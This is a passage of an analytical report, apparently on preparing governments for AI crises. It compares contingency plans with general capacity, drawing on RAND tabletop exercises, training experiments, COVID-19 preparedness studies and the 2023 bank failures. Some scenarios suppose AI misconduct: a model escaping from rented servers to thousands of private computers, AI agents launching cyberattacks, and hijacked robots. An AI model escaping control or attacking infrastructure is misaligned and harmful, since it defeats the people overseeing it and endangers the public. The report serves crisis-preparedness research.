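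This supports investing in expert staff, but it doesn't mean that one team could answer all of these questions. The engineers who can trace a cyberattack to an AI agent may know nothing about viruses or Chinese strategy. The scenarios share a narrower need for someone in government who can examine a model and say what it can do.

Several of the recurring requests are also for measures that people must agree on in advance. The European officials wanted thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also wanted international frameworks that could take effect quickly, because negotiations in the exercise were too slow. A threshold can apply to many different crises if, like China's severity levels, it is based on the harm rather than the cause.

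In the second turn in Europe, a competitor released a model as capable as FlowGPT with few safeguards. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had over a single developer. Powers over AI companies helped in the first half of the crisis but mostly failed in the second, although the cyberattacks were of the same kind. Hardened infrastructure would have helped in both halves.

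Requests that recur across scenarios are better evidence than requests from one, but these results are not independent because RAND designed all four exercises. Notetakers in its American series also look for key issues, capabilities and playbooks each time. Smith and colleagues plan to combine results across scenarios to find the capabilities and playbooks useful in several. Girven, describing the early runs, said the common themes of Two Moonshots were technical verification, frameworks for dealing with leading AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly. Most of these would also fit Robot Insurgency.

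### Exercises at AI companies

AI companies hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

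The planning that Curi describes includes a search for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before the event. The executives did not expect Congress to pass regulation at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws and policies that politicians would turn to afterwards. The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move fast to shut AI down, but would be hindered by a Congress that might lack the necessary expertise, an economy that depends on AI construction, and open-weight models already in circulation.

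If crisis responses mostly draw on whatever is already available, as Chatham House found, this is a sensible use of the companies' time. It also builds some general capacity, since a member of Congress who understands AI will be useful in any AI crisis. But the companies are choosing what to teach, and they have a large interest in what Congress does next. Politicians who learn about AI mainly from them would be much like the European officials who had only the developer's account. Knowing how Congress will react also would not stop the cyberattack. OpenAI's exercises may well cover how to stop it, but the company gave no details.

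Earlier exercises with the companies focused on the attack itself. In June 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a US government partnership with industry, held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia with more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies. Officials from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants practised sharing information about current threats between government and industry. The organisers did not disclose the scenario, but a channel for threat information should be useful whatever the scenario was.

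Members of Congress have also taken part in exercises that AI companies did not run. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one that the Washington think tank led on 21 July 2026 with members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

### What a discussion cannot test

RAND's exercises show what informed people ask for after an hour or two of thinking about an unfamiliar crisis. This is useful because real officials may have little more time than that, but the exercises are much weaker evidence about what would help those officials.

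The scenario strongly influences what participants request. Participants facing an engineered virus put biological surveillance first, and those facing hijacked robots wanted to switch robots off. The scenario library of Mengesha and colleagues has the same problem, but they rated each capability in every scenario, while RAND's participants mentioned only what occurred to them in their own scenario.

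Repeating an exercise can reveal something that most groups miss, such as the need for secure communications, but it does not correct for the effects of the exercise's design. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 facilitated games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. They found that races between AI developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Both conclusions are plausible, but they describe what happened in a simulated world whose designers had decided how races and cooperation would work.

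RAND's analysts also process the requests. Notetakers record the needs that participants state and those that the discussion only implies, and analysts turn the notes into lists. In Robot Insurgency, for example, participants asked which systems they could shut down, and the analysts inferred a need to know what was deployed across the country. The inference is reasonable, but a reader of the final list cannot always tell whether a participant asked for something or an analyst inferred it.

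Participants did not have to work within a budget, so their requests are of limited use to someone choosing between general capacity and contingency plans. They asked for fast analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan, and did not have to give up any of the three. An exercise in which each group could fund only one would be better evidence of their priorities.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports, as a common finding across the centre's work on advanced AI, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The centre's exercises would probably have produced that finding whether or not it is true, because a group with two hours cannot build anything, so whatever it lacks looks like something that someone should have prepared. The exercises don't show what a government could improvise over several months, although some crises last that long.

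Most importantly, the exercises don't test whether the measures work. A participant can order a data centre to be isolated, but the facilitator's script determines what happens next. In the more than 1,400 player hours that Girven counted, a company's lawyers could block a shutdown order, or a backup system could turn out to be broken, only if someone had written that into the scenario. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups a fast attribution capability, or ready-made playbooks to criticise. Comparing those groups with earlier ones could show whether a capability changes people's decisions, but not whether the decisions were right.

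### Practice under unfamiliar conditions

Even if an exercise provides little evidence about which measures work, it may make the participants better at handling crises. That would be general capacity only if practice on one crisis helps in a different one. An old theory holds that training works only when it shares elements with the real task, which soldiers express as "train how you fight". If the similarity had to be very close, rehearsing the wrong scenario would be a waste of time.

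*Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (Driskell, Johnston and Salas, 2001) reports a laboratory test of stress training. The researchers measured how well people performed a task under stress and how stressed they felt, once before any stress training and again after training designed for that task and source of stress. Trainees then faced either a new source of stress or a new task. The benefits of the training remained in both cases.

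A later experiment took people out of the laboratory. McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to two groups of 15. Everyone first learned to make turns in a flight simulator. Those in one group then put a foot in ice water for five minutes while an experimenter read them advice to breathe normally, concentrate on the task, ignore the discomfort and pay close attention to the flying instructions. They practised in the simulator for ten more minutes with the foot still in the water. The other group spent the same time in the simulator without the ice water or the advice, first rehearsing mentally and then flying.

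All 30 then flew a real light aircraft for 15 minutes, making ten turns on instruments while blinders hid the view outside. The people with stress training flew more smoothly, according to the aircraft's recordings, and flight instructors who did not know which group they belonged to rated their flying higher. The groups had performed equally well at the start and had spent equal time in the simulator, so extra practice does not explain the difference. The experiment is small, though, and only the source of stress changed between the simulator and the aircraft, since the trainees made the same kind of turns with the same display in both.

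Earlier research had similar results. McClernon and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Johnston and Cannon-Bowers, which covered 37 studies of training that teaches a task, then ways of coping with stress, and then combines the two. In 67% of the studies, people performed significantly better on a stressful task after the training, though this figure does not measure the size of the improvements.

These experiments concern individuals, and the ability to stay composed and pay attention seems to carry over. Tyre wanted researchers to have this ability in the crunch period. A composed official still has to know whom to call, which depends on how well people work together.

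Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, studied coordination directly by assigning 26 teams to three kinds of training for flying a simulated drone. Some teams learned by a traditional procedural method, and others had cross-training, which aims to give team members shared knowledge of the work. The rest had perturbation training, in which trainers restricted how members could interact, so that they had to find new ways to coordinate while still learning. A trainer might, for instance, block the usual route for a piece of information.

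Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to new situations. Perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in one test and gained the most shared knowledge about teamwork. Procedurally trained teams adapted least well.

The experiment had only 26 teams across three methods, an average of fewer than nine per method, and no method had the best results on every test. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) extended the idea to human-robot pairs in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* and reported high team performance. That is encouraging, but it does not replicate the original experiment with human teams.

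Gorman and colleagues compared ways of practising a task and did not test whether teams do better with a procedure than without one. The results for their procedural teams are a reason to worry about officials who have only ever rehearsed a plan as written, but they are not evidence that those officials would do better without the plan.

The unfamiliar missions were also only moderately new, because the teams still flew the same kind of simulated drone. The nearest equivalent for a government is a crisis it has planned for but with different details, such as a model that escapes to private computers instead of rented servers. An event that nobody has imagined would be a much bigger change. Drone teams also share an aim and can find out within minutes whether a new way of working succeeds, whereas ministries may disagree about their aims. Adaptability also cannot give officials legal powers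 that Parliament or Congress has not granted. The results apply most directly to small groups inside a government, such as the staff of a crisis centre or the engineers who examine AI models.

For those groups, the experiments suggest an easy way to improve ordinary rehearsals. RAND's scenarios already disrupt participants' ideas in the second turn, but two turns are few compared with nine missions, and the participants are often not the people who would have to respond. An agency could rehearse its own plans with its own staff, each time removing something different that the plan relies on. Halfway through the procedure for an escaped model, the organiser might announce that the cloud company cannot be reached by phone, or that the model has already left the rented servers.

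## Comparing countries' preparation for COVID-19

Unlike an exercise, COVID-19 offers a rough test of whether preparation saves lives. The test is possible because the virus reached nearly every country within months, and experts had already scored many of them on their preparedness. Researchers can check whether high-scoring countries lost fewer people, and whether broad social strengths such as public trust mattered more.

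### What the scores measure

Most of this research uses the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and its partners first published in late 2019. According to *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025), assessors use public documents to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six equally weighted categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, following international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and infrastructure.

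Since 2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) has offered the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) to governments that want to find gaps in their defences, and more than 100 countries have volunteered. The developers of the GHS Index worried that self-assessment and voluntary participation made JEE scores hard to compare, but the two measures largely agree. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

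Neither measure tests contingency plans alone. The GHS Index scores countries on whether they have and rehearse a national emergency plan, but also on general capacity, such as laboratories, epidemiologists and hospital beds, and on national traits that no health ministry controls. Because assessors work from documents, a plan can raise a country's score even if it was written for influenza, as Britain's was.

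### The case for trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It examined infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who died), because a country may be good at preventing infections but bad at treating patients, or the reverse. Both figures came from models that correct for unreported cases and deaths.

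The researchers first removed the effects of conditions that governments could do little about during the pandemic. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and national income. For deaths, the most important was age, which accounted for about 47% of the variation between countries. The researchers also adjusted deaths for income, obesity, smoking and several other risks. They then compared the remaining differences with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time.

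The GHS Index, the JEE and their components had no meaningful association with adjusted rates of infection or death. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, for example, all had low scores and low rates of both. But countries had fewer infections where more people trusted the government, and fewer still where more people said in surveys that most people can be trusted.

To show the size of the association, Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many fewer infections there would have been if every country had been at least as trusting as Denmark, which ranks at about the 75th percentile. They fitted a line relating trust to infections, used it to predict the reduction in each country below Denmark if its trust rose to the Danish level, and added up the reductions. For example, if the line implied that doubling trust goes with 30% fewer infections, the estimate would be 30% fewer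 infections in a country with half of Denmark's trust and no change in a country with more trust than Denmark.

By this estimate, Danish levels of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections (uncertainty range 24 to 51%), and Danish levels of trust in government about 13% (6 to 18%). Bollyky and colleagues stress that both figures assume trust caused the difference. The ranges cover errors in the data and the fitted line, but not the possibility that this assumption is wrong. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of trust.

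### The case for the indices

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, judged the index more favourably. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 1 means a country did as well as the United States, and the world average was 1.79.

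Countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths before the age adjustment, because they tend to be rich and have older populations, but fewer deaths after it. Among countries with equal incomes, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, so a 20-point gap would correspond to a difference of about 0.84.

Under-reporting also made prepared countries look worse in early comparisons, because countries with good laboratories and registries find more of their COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) links better preparation to more complete data. Adjusting for age and under-reporting helps explain the early studies' results better than those of Bollyky and colleagues, who had already made both adjustments, so the disagreement must have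 other causes.

| | Bollyky and colleagues | Ledesma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Infections, and deaths per infection, separately | All excess deaths, compared with the number expected for the country's ages |
| Adjustments | Age, income, season, altitude, obesity, smoking and others | Age and income |
| End of period | September 2021 | December 2021 |
| Higher GHS score | No meaningful association | Fewer deaths |

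The choice of outcome could explain some of the difference between the two papers' results. If prepared countries had slightly fewer infections and slightly fewer deaths per infection, each association might be too weak to detect, even though their combined effect on deaths was large enough to detect. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were overwhelmed. The later study also made fewer adjustments, so its association between the index and deaths may partly reflect national traits that the earlier study had adjusted for. Neither paper tests these explanations.

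A larger problem is that the favourable result depends on which estimates of deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, as Bollyky and colleagues had. When they substituted estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. For countries scoring below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, and most of these countries lack reliable death records, so every estimate relies heavily on modelling. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sources rely too much on reported deaths, which surveys in Africa suggest are about a tenth of the true number. They may be right, but the case for the index would then rest mostly on unrecorded deaths. Two of the researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the index's 2021 edition, though the team did publish the unfavourable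 results from the other estimates.

### Plans compared with everything else

Ledesma and colleagues also report results for separate parts of the index, which come closer to a comparison between contingency plans and general capacity. The table gives each item's correlation with the age-adjusted death ratio. More negative numbers mean a stronger association with fewer deaths.

| Item in the index | Correlation |
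|---|---|
| Effectiveness of government | −0.60 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Rehearsing plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

Plans, emergency operations and trained epidemiologists were all much weaker predictors than effective government. A planner could pay for general capacity such as emergency operations and epidemiologists, but a ministry can't buy effective government with next year's budget. After an adjustment for income, effective government still passed the strict statistical threshold set to account for testing 57 measures, while the broader item for emergency planning did not.

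The United States had both plans and capacity but used them badly. It had the highest GHS score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower death ratios. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this to differences in strategy between states, early rules that slowed the supply of tests, and mixed messages to the public.

The result most favorable to planning comes from Headley and colleagues, who studied routine childhood vaccination instead of disputed death counts. They reasoned that a resilient health system would keep vaccinating children during the pandemic, and compared changes in vaccination rates before and after 2020 across 191 countries. The 22 countries that scored at least 57 avoided an average fall of about 0.9 percentage points a year. The benefit was 1.8 points for countries with very high scores on emergency planning, compared with 1.0 for those that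 the World Bank rated highest for effective government.

These figures are weak evidence that plans helped more than effective government did. The planning figure compares only the top 2% of countries, perhaps four of them, with the rest, and its margin of error includes the figure for effective government. Headley and colleagues also tried many cut-off scores and reported the lowest at which a benefit appeared, which makes a chance finding more likely.

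### Wealth, timing and islands

Later studies give more reason to think that the index partly measures how rich and well governed a country is. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all of them, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and lost fewer people, and that difference alone can produce an association in the combined data. But a modest benefit would be hard to detect in such small groups. Early detection was one of only two categories clearly linked to fewer deaths in 2021, which gives some support for funding surveillance.

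Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, addressed the overlap between national traits by averaging the results of very many statistical models, each with a different mix of explanations. They used WHO estimates of excess deaths in 162 countries in 2020, before most people could get a vaccine. The rule of law was among the strongest predictors of fewer deaths, while higher GHS Index scores strongly predicted more deaths. They suggest that the countries most at risk may have prepared the most.

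The year studied may also matter. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that in the larger EU countries and Britain, higher scores were associated with more COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, had no association with deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021. Perhaps the virus reached well-connected countries first. Or perhaps countries needed a year to turn laboratories and money into mass testing and vaccination, in which case this kind of capacity would be much less useful in an AI crisis that lasts four days.

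PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. Many islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, an ability the index hardly measures. A broad score can therefore miss the capability that decides the outcome, and any ranking of general capacity for AI crises carries the same risk.

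### How far the evidence on trust goes

Trust may be a proxy for other factors, since Bollyky and colleagues tested their measures one at a time and found that low trust between people was closely correlated with income inequality and corruption. Badly functioning institutions may explain both people's distrust of strangers and the failures in the pandemic. Brown and colleagues' result for the rule of law is consistent with this, but they did not include trust as an explanatory variable, so their study cannot separate the effects of trust and institutions. Ledesma and colleagues found fewer deaths where people had confidence in their government, but no clear association between deaths and trust in the government's medical advice after adjusting for income.

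The most plausible way for trust to reduce infections is through compliance. People who trust the government are more likely to follow its advice, and people who trust one another expect their neighbours to follow it too. Surveys during Ebola outbreaks and the 2009 influenza pandemic support this. In Bollyky and colleagues' data, more trusting countries vaccinated more of their people, though the researchers checked this only in richer countries, where vaccines were available. Vaccination cannot be the whole explanation, because trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months. The researchers also reported that reductions in movement, measured with smartphone data, were associated with low corruption but not with trust. Trust was not associated with the share of infected people who died, as one would expect if it affects people's behaviour more than their medical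 treatment.

Even if trust did cause all of the estimated reduction, the Danish comparison does not show how a government could increase trust or how much that would cost. Building trust by reducing inequality or corruption could take decades, but trust in a particular emergency response may grow faster. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for infected people, and local liaison teams in Sierra Leone increased acceptance of vaccine trials. An AI crisis could be over before such work had any effect, so governments would need to establish local contacts beforehand.

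### Which AI crises depend on the public

Controlling a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus would depend on public cooperation in almost the same way as controlling COVID-19 did. Managing a long shutdown of power or communications, such as the last stage of Gruetzemacher's plan, would also depend on it, because people would have to accept rationing and believe official estimates of how long the shutdown would last. If AI-generated messages started a bank run, the government would need depositors to believe its denial.

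The escaped-model scenario could belong to either group. While the model runs on rented servers, the outcome depends on its developer, a cloud company and a few officials, and public trust makes little difference. If it spreads to thousands of private computers, public trust matters more, because the owners have to disconnect them or install an update at the government's request. The theft of a model's weights, or a dispute between two governments over a secret training run, would mostly involve small groups of specialists.

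Trust in government could even make some AI crises worse. If officials were using AI to seize power, a trusting public would be slower to resist them, although trust between citizens might help people organise.

In crises that a few organisations would handle, the response would depend on whether a company's engineers tell officials bad news early and whether officials believe them. Surveys of national trust do not measure this, and a country could have high national trust but little trust between engineers and officials, or the reverse.

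## Case histories of plans that met a different crisis

Case histories can show which preparations responders actually used, whereas national scores treat preparation as a single quantity. British officials had planned for influenza and faced COVID-19 instead, vaccine researchers had worked on one coronavirus when another appeared, and Swiss and American regulators had rules for failing banks when several failed in March 2023. In each case, responders used some of the preparations as written, adapted others and found the rest useless.

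### Britain's influenza plan

The Department of Health published its influenza pandemic strategy in November 2011 and had not updated it when COVID-19 arrived. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the COVID-19 public inquiry, it was Britain's only strategy for an outbreak on that scale. The strategy was meant to be adaptable to other diseases, an idea officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

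The strategy's central assumption was that a new virus would almost certainly spread through Britain whatever the government did. It also assumed that half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of them would die, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in 2020. The aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The strategy therefore contained much about what hospitals should expect and little about how to slow an epidemic. When ministers decided in early 2020 that they wanted to slow the epidemic, they abandoned the strategy almost at once.

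Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that planning to manage deaths instead of preventing them was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. If he is right, the strategy might have been no better suited to a severe influenza pandemic. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months, so he had a reason to blame the thinking he inherited. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary in 2011, has a reason to defend it. In Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry Debate* (2024), he said he had asked for an evaluation of efforts to contain the 2009 swine flu, and officials had looked carefully at how they might do more. Hallett points out that nobody properly tested the strategy. Ministers rejected it, which is weaker evidence against it than if they had followed it and failed.

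### The missing tests

Britain also had a separate programme for rare and deadly infections such as Ebola. It relied on testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating anyone who might be infected, the same methods ministers wanted in 2020. But the programme was tiny. Its four new centres for airborne diseases had two beds each, and Public Health England, the agency responsible, called an outbreak of a few hundred cases "large-scale". The influenza strategy was on the right scale but lacked these methods. Hallett finds that COVID-19 fell into the gap between the two, and that nobody could explain to her why the gap existed.

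In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, with 50 cases and 650 contacts. The participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak the year before. They asked for a plan to expand testing, a briefing on the Korean response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone or produced the briefing. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. According to Hallett, nobody in the department or the agency considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

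South Korea had prepared for another MERS outbreak by adding isolation beds and building a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with COVID-19, while Britain had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch. South Korea's preparation for MERS worked against COVID-19 because health workers could control both diseases by finding infected people early.

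### The draft bill

After Exercise Cygnus, a new board of officials set out to fix the weaknesses the exercise had exposed. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. The board did finish a draft law that would give the government temporary powers in an influenza pandemic.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2023) is dated 21 January 2020. It begins by defining the emergency period, then allows regulators to register extra nurses and other health workers. The UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill* begins by defining coronavirus, then has almost the same heading about nurses as the influenza draft. Future Care Capital, summarising a National Audit Office report, says the influenza draft became the basis for the Coronavirus Act. The Act became law on 25 March, 64 days after the date on the draft.

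The draft was easy to adapt because much of it would suit any severe pandemic. *The Coronavirus Act Analysis* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2020) lists the Act's main purposes as letting retired nurses return to work, allowing courts to hold more hearings by video, reducing paperwork for hospitals and helping local services deal with more deaths. These measures all address staff shortages or excess deaths, and a severe influenza pandemic would have caused both.

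The Act contributed less to the lockdown, which the influenza strategy had not anticipated. As Sinclair notes, ministers made England's main lockdown regulations under a 1984 public health law. The new Act gave the Scottish and Northern Irish governments similar powers, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, and let the Treasury set up schemes such as furlough, which paid the wages of people who could not work.

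The Treasury had no plan for furlough. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months. He argued that the important preparation was to keep public finances strong enough to borrow heavily, since a plan is pointless if the government cannot pay for it. This is a good argument for general capacity, though it also defends his own spending cuts. Hallett accepts that a prescriptive plan would have helped little, but she thinks the Treasury could have worked out its main options in advance.

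### Help from a different plan

Britain's plans for leaving the European Union without an agreement provided some useful preparation for COVID-19. The government did this work, called Operation Yellowhammer, in 2018 and 2019. The work took staff away from pandemic planning, and the board responsible for the lessons of Cygnus did not meet for a year. But two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer also left Britain better prepared for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response. It had also learned how essential supplies reached the country and had built up stocks of critical medicines.

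Both men had been responsible for parts of this work. Hallett gives more weight to the harm, because a government that stops preparing for one emergency whenever another looks closer is under constant strain. She also finds that the pandemic work would have missed its deadline anyway.

| What Britain had | What happened to it in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Public health powers from 1984 | Ministers used them for England's lockdown regulations |
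| Stockpile of protective equipment | Hospitals and care services used it, but it was hard to distribute and some places ran short |
| Draft influenza bill | Officials adapted it into the Coronavirus Act |
| Staff and medicines for a no-deal Brexit | Officials redeployed them |
| Contact tracing for rare infections | It was far too small |
| Stockpile of influenza antivirals | It was useless against a coronavirus |
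| The 2011 strategy | Ministers abandoned it |

Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now thought more about flexible capabilities. Hallett wants both plans and capabilities. She recommends a strategy that sets out possible responses to each of many scenarios, and she wants the government to keep the basic structure of the testing system so that it can restart quickly.

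In its response to her report, the UK Government (2025) rejected a single national strategy as unwieldy. It is instead writing health plans for each way that a disease can spread, beginning with diseases of the lungs and airways. That plan would cover influenza, MERS and COVID-19, so officials could no longer plan the methods for one disease separately from the scale of another. Officials will also broaden the draft law into an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with options for a range of diseases, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

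### A vaccine design that moved between viruses

Work on MERS was put to better use in vaccine laboratories than in the British civil service. After the disease appeared in 2012, Barney Graham's group at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worked with the structural biologists Jason McLellan and Andrew Ward to find a vaccine. Coronaviruses enter cells using the spike, a surface protein that changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike before it changes, but a spike protein made in a laboratory tends to flip into its later shape. A vaccine based on that protein may teach the immune system to recognise the wrong target.

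In work published in 2017, the researchers replaced two neighbouring amino acids in the protein with proline, which is unusually stiff, at a point where the spike has to bend. This held the spike in its early shape, and mice that received it produced more of the antibodies that stop the virus. The idea came from earlier work on RSV, a different virus that causes lung infections in babies. The researchers also tried the two prolines in the spikes of the 2003 SARS virus and a coronavirus that causes colds, so they had evidence before 2020 that the method worked across the coronavirus family.

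Scientists in China and Australia published the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020. The NIH group could find the matching positions in the virus's spike by comparing the sequences, and by 13 January it had settled on a design with Moderna. Moderna finished the first batch for human trials on 7 February. A volunteer in Seattle received the first dose on 16 March, 66 days after the genome appeared. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the NIH had taken 20 months to get from a genome to a human trial.

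The spike design accounts for only part of this speed. Moderna's vaccine consists of messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike. To make a vaccine against a different virus, the company changes the instructions and keeps nearly everything else, including most of the manufacturing process. It had already tested mRNA vaccines against several viruses in people, and had been planning a rehearsal with the NIH to see how fast they could make a vaccine against Nipah, an unrelated virus. The mRNA platform was therefore close to general capacity, while the prolines came from narrow knowledge about one family of viruses.

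Other vaccines give some idea of how much each part mattered. Researchers at Oxford put an unmodified spike into a harmless carrier virus that they had already used for an experimental MERS vaccine. They gave their first dose on 23 April, 104 days after the genome appeared. Their vaccine worked, but less well in trials than those of Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech, which used mRNA and the two prolines. The German company CureVac also used mRNA and the prolines, but its vaccine was only about 48% effective. These vaccines differed in dose and chemistry, and the companies tested them against different variants, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one part. It does show that the prolines were neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful vaccine.

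A government stockpile of millions of doses of MERS vaccine would probably have been of little use against COVID-19. The two viruses attach to different molecules on human cells, and their spikes differ too much for most antibodies against one to stop the other. However, the method for designing a MERS vaccine was adapted to the new virus within days.

The reused work shortened only the beginning of the process. Britain became the first country to authorise an mRNA vaccine on 2 December 2020, 327 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Trials with tens of thousands of people took most of that time, and researchers could not have run them before the disease existed.

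### The Credit Suisse plan

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on rules for "resolution", which means dealing with a failed bank without a public bailout or a wider panic. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reviews the first large test of these rules. The Swiss case is unusual because planners had foreseen the exact event, the failure of Credit Suisse, and had written a plan for it.

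Under the plan, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, would have wiped out the bank's shareholders and turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of its debt into new shares. FINMA had been preparing with foreign regulators since the summer of 2022 and had valued the bank twice. On Saturday 18 March 2023, it sent those regulators near-final legal documents. The bank would have reopened on Monday with a very large capital cushion, about 44% of its risk-weighted assets.

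On Sunday, the Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger.

The plan for Credit Suisse would have fixed a shortage of capital, but the bank still met its capital requirements. It was failing because customers no longer trusted it and were withdrawing their money. The authorities doubted that more capital would restore that trust. They also feared that imposing losses on bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread the panic. A takeover by a stronger bank gave customers a reason to trust Credit Suisse when it opened on Monday morning.

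The Financial Stability Board concludes that its rules are sound because they gave the Swiss a workable alternative, but it was judging rules it had written, and it consulted the authorities involved. FINMA says it would have carried out the plan if the merger talks had failed, so the plan had some value as a fallback. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that converting bonds held by Americans over a weekend would have raised legal problems. But the large investors whom the reviewers interviewed had expected the Swiss to use the plan, and they saw the failure as specific to Credit Suisse. Nobody can now find out whether the plan would have worked, because it was not used.

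Parts of the preparation did help. Swiss officials had been drafting a law that would let the state guarantee central bank loans to a bank in resolution. The government enacted the scheme by emergency decree that weekend, with up to 100 billion francs available. Officials had worked out the details for use both in and outside resolution, so they could apply it to the merger. Like Britain's influenza bill, the scheme was still useful after the plan it was meant to support had been set aside.

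### The bonds and the court

The authorities also used about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, whose contracts allowed the bank to write them down to zero in certain kinds of trouble. FINMA decided that the state's support had met the contractual condition and ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of them. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before any bondholder does, received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs.

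Thousands of bondholders went to court. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a lead case that the write-off was unlawful. It found that the condition in the contracts had not been met, because Credit Suisse had enough capital at the time and the state had supplied cash to meet withdrawals. It also held that the emergency decree was not a valid legal basis for the order. The court postponed deciding whether the bondholders would get their money back, and FINMA and UBS appealed.

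The bonds therefore had the same weakness as the plan, since both were designed for a shortage of capital. The bonds seemed to work during the crisis, and the legal problem became known more than two years later. Officials who stretch an AI emergency power to cover an unexpected case could similarly wait years to learn whether they were allowed to use it.

### Broad powers in the United States

American regulators had almost no plan for the US banks that failed in March 2023. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. The bank had filed its first resolution plan only three months before, and officials were still reviewing it. Signature Bank, which failed on 12 March, had never filed one.

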